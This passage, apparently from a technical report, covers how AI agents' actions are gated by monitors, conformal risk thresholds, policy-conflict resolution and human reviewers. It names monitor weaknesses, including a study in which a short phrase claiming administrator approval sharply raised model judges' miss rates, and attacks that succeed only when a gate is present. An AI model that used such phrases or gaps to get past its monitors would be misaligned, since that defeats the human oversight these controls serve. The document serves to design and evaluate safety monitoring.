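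4. With a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions, 4.3% is in the middle band, so the system asks a person. The missing approval would lead to the same result even if both monitors had permitted the email.

The question should go to the manager who can release customer data, because only that manager can confirm whether the release was approved. If it was, the email goes out.

Under UPA's order, the reviewer's denial would block the email if a policy turned it into a deny. Here it only raises the probability of harm. The result depends on the invented numbers. If the person stops only half of harmful actions, the band ends at 3.4% and the system blocks the email. The system also blocks the email if it uses the classifier's raw score, which raised the probability of harm to 24%.

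### Setting the band with conformal risk control

The cost formulas need calibrated probabilities, which many monitors don't provide. Conformal risk control needs only scores that tend to be higher for harmful actions, plus a set of labelled examples. In CORA, a model gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues then choose the threshold below which the agent acts without asking:

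1. Collect n labelled actions that played no part in training the model.
2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful actions that score at or below it. Call this number k.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α, the risk budget.

With 999 examples and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let at most nine harmful examples through. The extra 1 in the formula covers the possibility that the next action is harmful and also gets through. If new actions are exchangeable with the examples, the expected share of proposals that are harmful and run automatically is at most α.

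That share is measured against all proposals, so the guarantee is weak when harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the system can allow everything and still meet a 1% budget. The harmful share of the actions that run can also exceed α, although Feng and colleagues describe α as the limit on that share. With a 1% budget, if the agent runs half of its proposals automatically, up to 2% of those could be harmful.

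Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, avoids the first problem by calibrating only on harmful actions, so that the budget limits the share of harmful actions that get through. A 5% limit requires at least 19 harmful examples, because with 18 the formula gives 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the monitor misses none. Ray tested 23 model judges on a set with 35 harmful examples and calibrated on half of the set at a time. At a 5% limit, the method made every judge block everything, which was unavoidable with only 17 or 18 harmful examples. At a 10% limit, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of harmful cases but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

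The designer could set the band's upper limit with the same method by swapping the labels. Suppose there are 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. For a target miss rate of at most 10%, the lower limit could go where at most 19 harmful examples score below it. For a target false-block rate of at most 0.5%, the upper limit could go where at most nine harmless examples score above it. A person would review the actions that score between the two limits.

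The limit on missed harms is harder to meet on long tasks. To keep the risk of a missed harm at 5% over 50 steps, Ray's basic method divides that 5% by 50, which leaves 0.1% per step and requires at least 999 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division but requires a set of comparable tasks.

Exchangeability is the most fragile assumption, as with the other conformal methods. Feng and colleagues adjust for known changes by giving more weight to examples from apps that have become more common, but this doesn't help against an attacker. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges tested rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold.

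The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the risk within budget for, say, 95% of such sets, but requires a more cautious threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates each type of field in a tool call separately, so a company could set a smaller budget for an email's recipient than for its subject line.

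A system can meet the budget without being useful, for example by referring everything to a person. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore first finds all the thresholds that meet the budget, then chooses among them by weighing the remaining risk against the number of interventions. Gu and colleagues proved that declining low-confidence cases can improve accuracy only if right answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. A monitor that scores attacks no higher than harmless documents would send the person the wrong cases.

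CORA's own results are mixed. Of 150 harmful phone tasks, 80% ended with the correct response with CORA, compared with 44% with the AutoGLM agent alone. But CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above AutoGLM's 3.6%. On harmless tasks, it rarely intervened unnecessarily (0.4%).

### Scored conditions that fire together

A team may also use scores as conditions in ordinary rules, but two such conditions can be true at once even if the team meant them to be mutually exclusive. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that sends each question to a suitable language model. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5, and the mathematics rule applies because it has higher priority. An agent's email rules could fail in the same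 way if a rule allowing "routine correspondence" had priority over one blocking "bulk exports".

The type of condition determines how well software can find such conflicts in advance. For exact conditions, such as group membership, a solver can check every case. Other conditions compare a text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with a reference point for each category. Each of these conditions covers a circular region on a sphere, so simple geometry can show whether two regions overlap. With similarity thresholds of 0.8, they overlap if the angle between the reference points is less than about 74 degrees. For conditions that use a trained classifier, Liu and colleagues argue that no method can determine whether they overlap without knowing which inputs will arrive.

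Their remedy for embeddings is to normalize the scores across categories. The system divides each score by a small constant, the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. With a third category at 0.31 and a temperature of 0.1, mathematics gets 0.02 and science 0.97, so only the science rule fires. (The paper prints 0.24 and 0.72, which don't follow from its formula, but science still scores highest.) The threshold should be at least 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove their result for temperatures close to zero, but also claim that at ordinary temperatures any threshold above 1/k is enough to prevent two rules from firing together when there are k categories. But if three categories score 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, two would fire at a threshold of 0.4.

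Rescaling scores to sum to 1 works for categories that exclude each other, such as a document's main subject, but it would be dangerous for harm monitors. If an email scores 0.9 for a planted instruction and 0.9 for a leaked key, each score becomes 0.5 and neither exceeds the threshold, so those scores should stay separate. Where two conditions can both be true, whoever writes the rules can add a third rule for the overlap. Liu and colleagues propose a decision-tree format that requires a rule for every case. Their language already lets users list sample questions with expected results and run them as tests, which is the best available check for classifiers.

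### Merging redactions, logs and other duties

Checkers may also attach obligations to their verdicts, such as redacting a file or logging an action. XACML returns only the obligations whose effect matches the final decision. UPA collects the obligations of every policy that matches the request and carries them out in order before an allowed action runs. If the system can't complete a mandatory obligation, the action fails. In one of the paper's examples, a request to summarize an employee's contract matches a permission, a data-protection policy and an audit policy. The system removes personal data and passwords from the text, records the request, and then passes the text to the model.

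Duties that only add something, such as writing two separate log entries, are easy to merge. Edits are harder because their order matters. Suppose the privacy team wants phone numbers removed from the customer list, the security team wants the file encrypted, and the auditors want a copy. Redaction should come first, because the redaction software can't read an encrypted file and a copy made before redaction would contain the phone numbers.

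Joch merges edits in the order the operator lists the checkers, and still blocks the action if any checker denies it. The fixed order makes the result predictable, but a later edit can undo an earlier one, and the action has changed since the checkers approved it. The system should therefore check the edited version again before running it. An edit can also have the same effect as a false block. For example, if a checker removes the email addresses from a mailing list being sent to a partner, the partner receives a file it can't use.

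Some pairs of duties can't both be fulfilled in any order, such as keeping a copy for seven years and deleting all copies after 30 days. The system should treat these as a conflict and ask a person. Baracaldo also points out that whoever has to fulfil an obligation may lack the necessary permissions. The system should check for this before it sends an email, since it can't take the email back.

### Guarantees for hard and soft policies together

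Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM Research, reviews how current systems resolve conflicts between policies, including fixed precedence, voting and similarity to the user's request, and concludes that "none of these approaches provide formal guarantees when policies span multiple enforcement types". For example, a content rule that a model enforces might conflict with an exact access rule. The conclusion covers the approaches in the survey and doesn't rule out a future method that provides such guarantees.

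Each layer of the layered rule can have its own guarantee. A proof can establish that a ban always blocks when its condition is true, and conformal calibration can limit the monitors' misses under its assumptions. But if a ban's condition is a model's judgement, neither guarantee covers the model's errors. UPA allows such bans. For example, a policy can deny any request that a language model gives a threat score of at least 0.8. The policy will always deny a request with that score, but the system can still miss an attack that the model scores too low. Ray's proof of what exact rules can enforce also assumes that their conditions are judged correctly.

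### Field data that would settle the band

Teams mainly need to know how well people review an agent's actions during ordinary work. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions among real requests, as Anthropic did in its study, and vary the number of requests each reviewer gets. With about 100 planted actions at each workload, they could measure the share caught to within ten percentage points. They could also record how often reviewers wrongly reject harmless actions and how long each decision takes. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as dangerous, so the team should agree on labels for the planted actions before the test. In Turan's study, three model-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately, and one rated 87 of 125 actions safe while another rated 45 safe.

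Logs from an agent that ran without blocks aren't enough to decide where to set the band, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that blocked relatively few calls. The gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. A stricter gate prevented 34 attacks and allowed 5 new ones. In a larger set of runs, this stricter gate blocked 78% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 25% to 18%.

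A company could instead assign sessions at random to different bands and compare the harms, completed tasks and time lost. It should also count how often users switch the checks off, since before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If one action in 10,000 causes harm under one band and one in 20,000 does under another, each group needs about 470,000 actions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large vendor can collect that many quickly. A smaller company could measure its reviewers and false blocks itself, and rely on a vendor's trial for the rate of harm.
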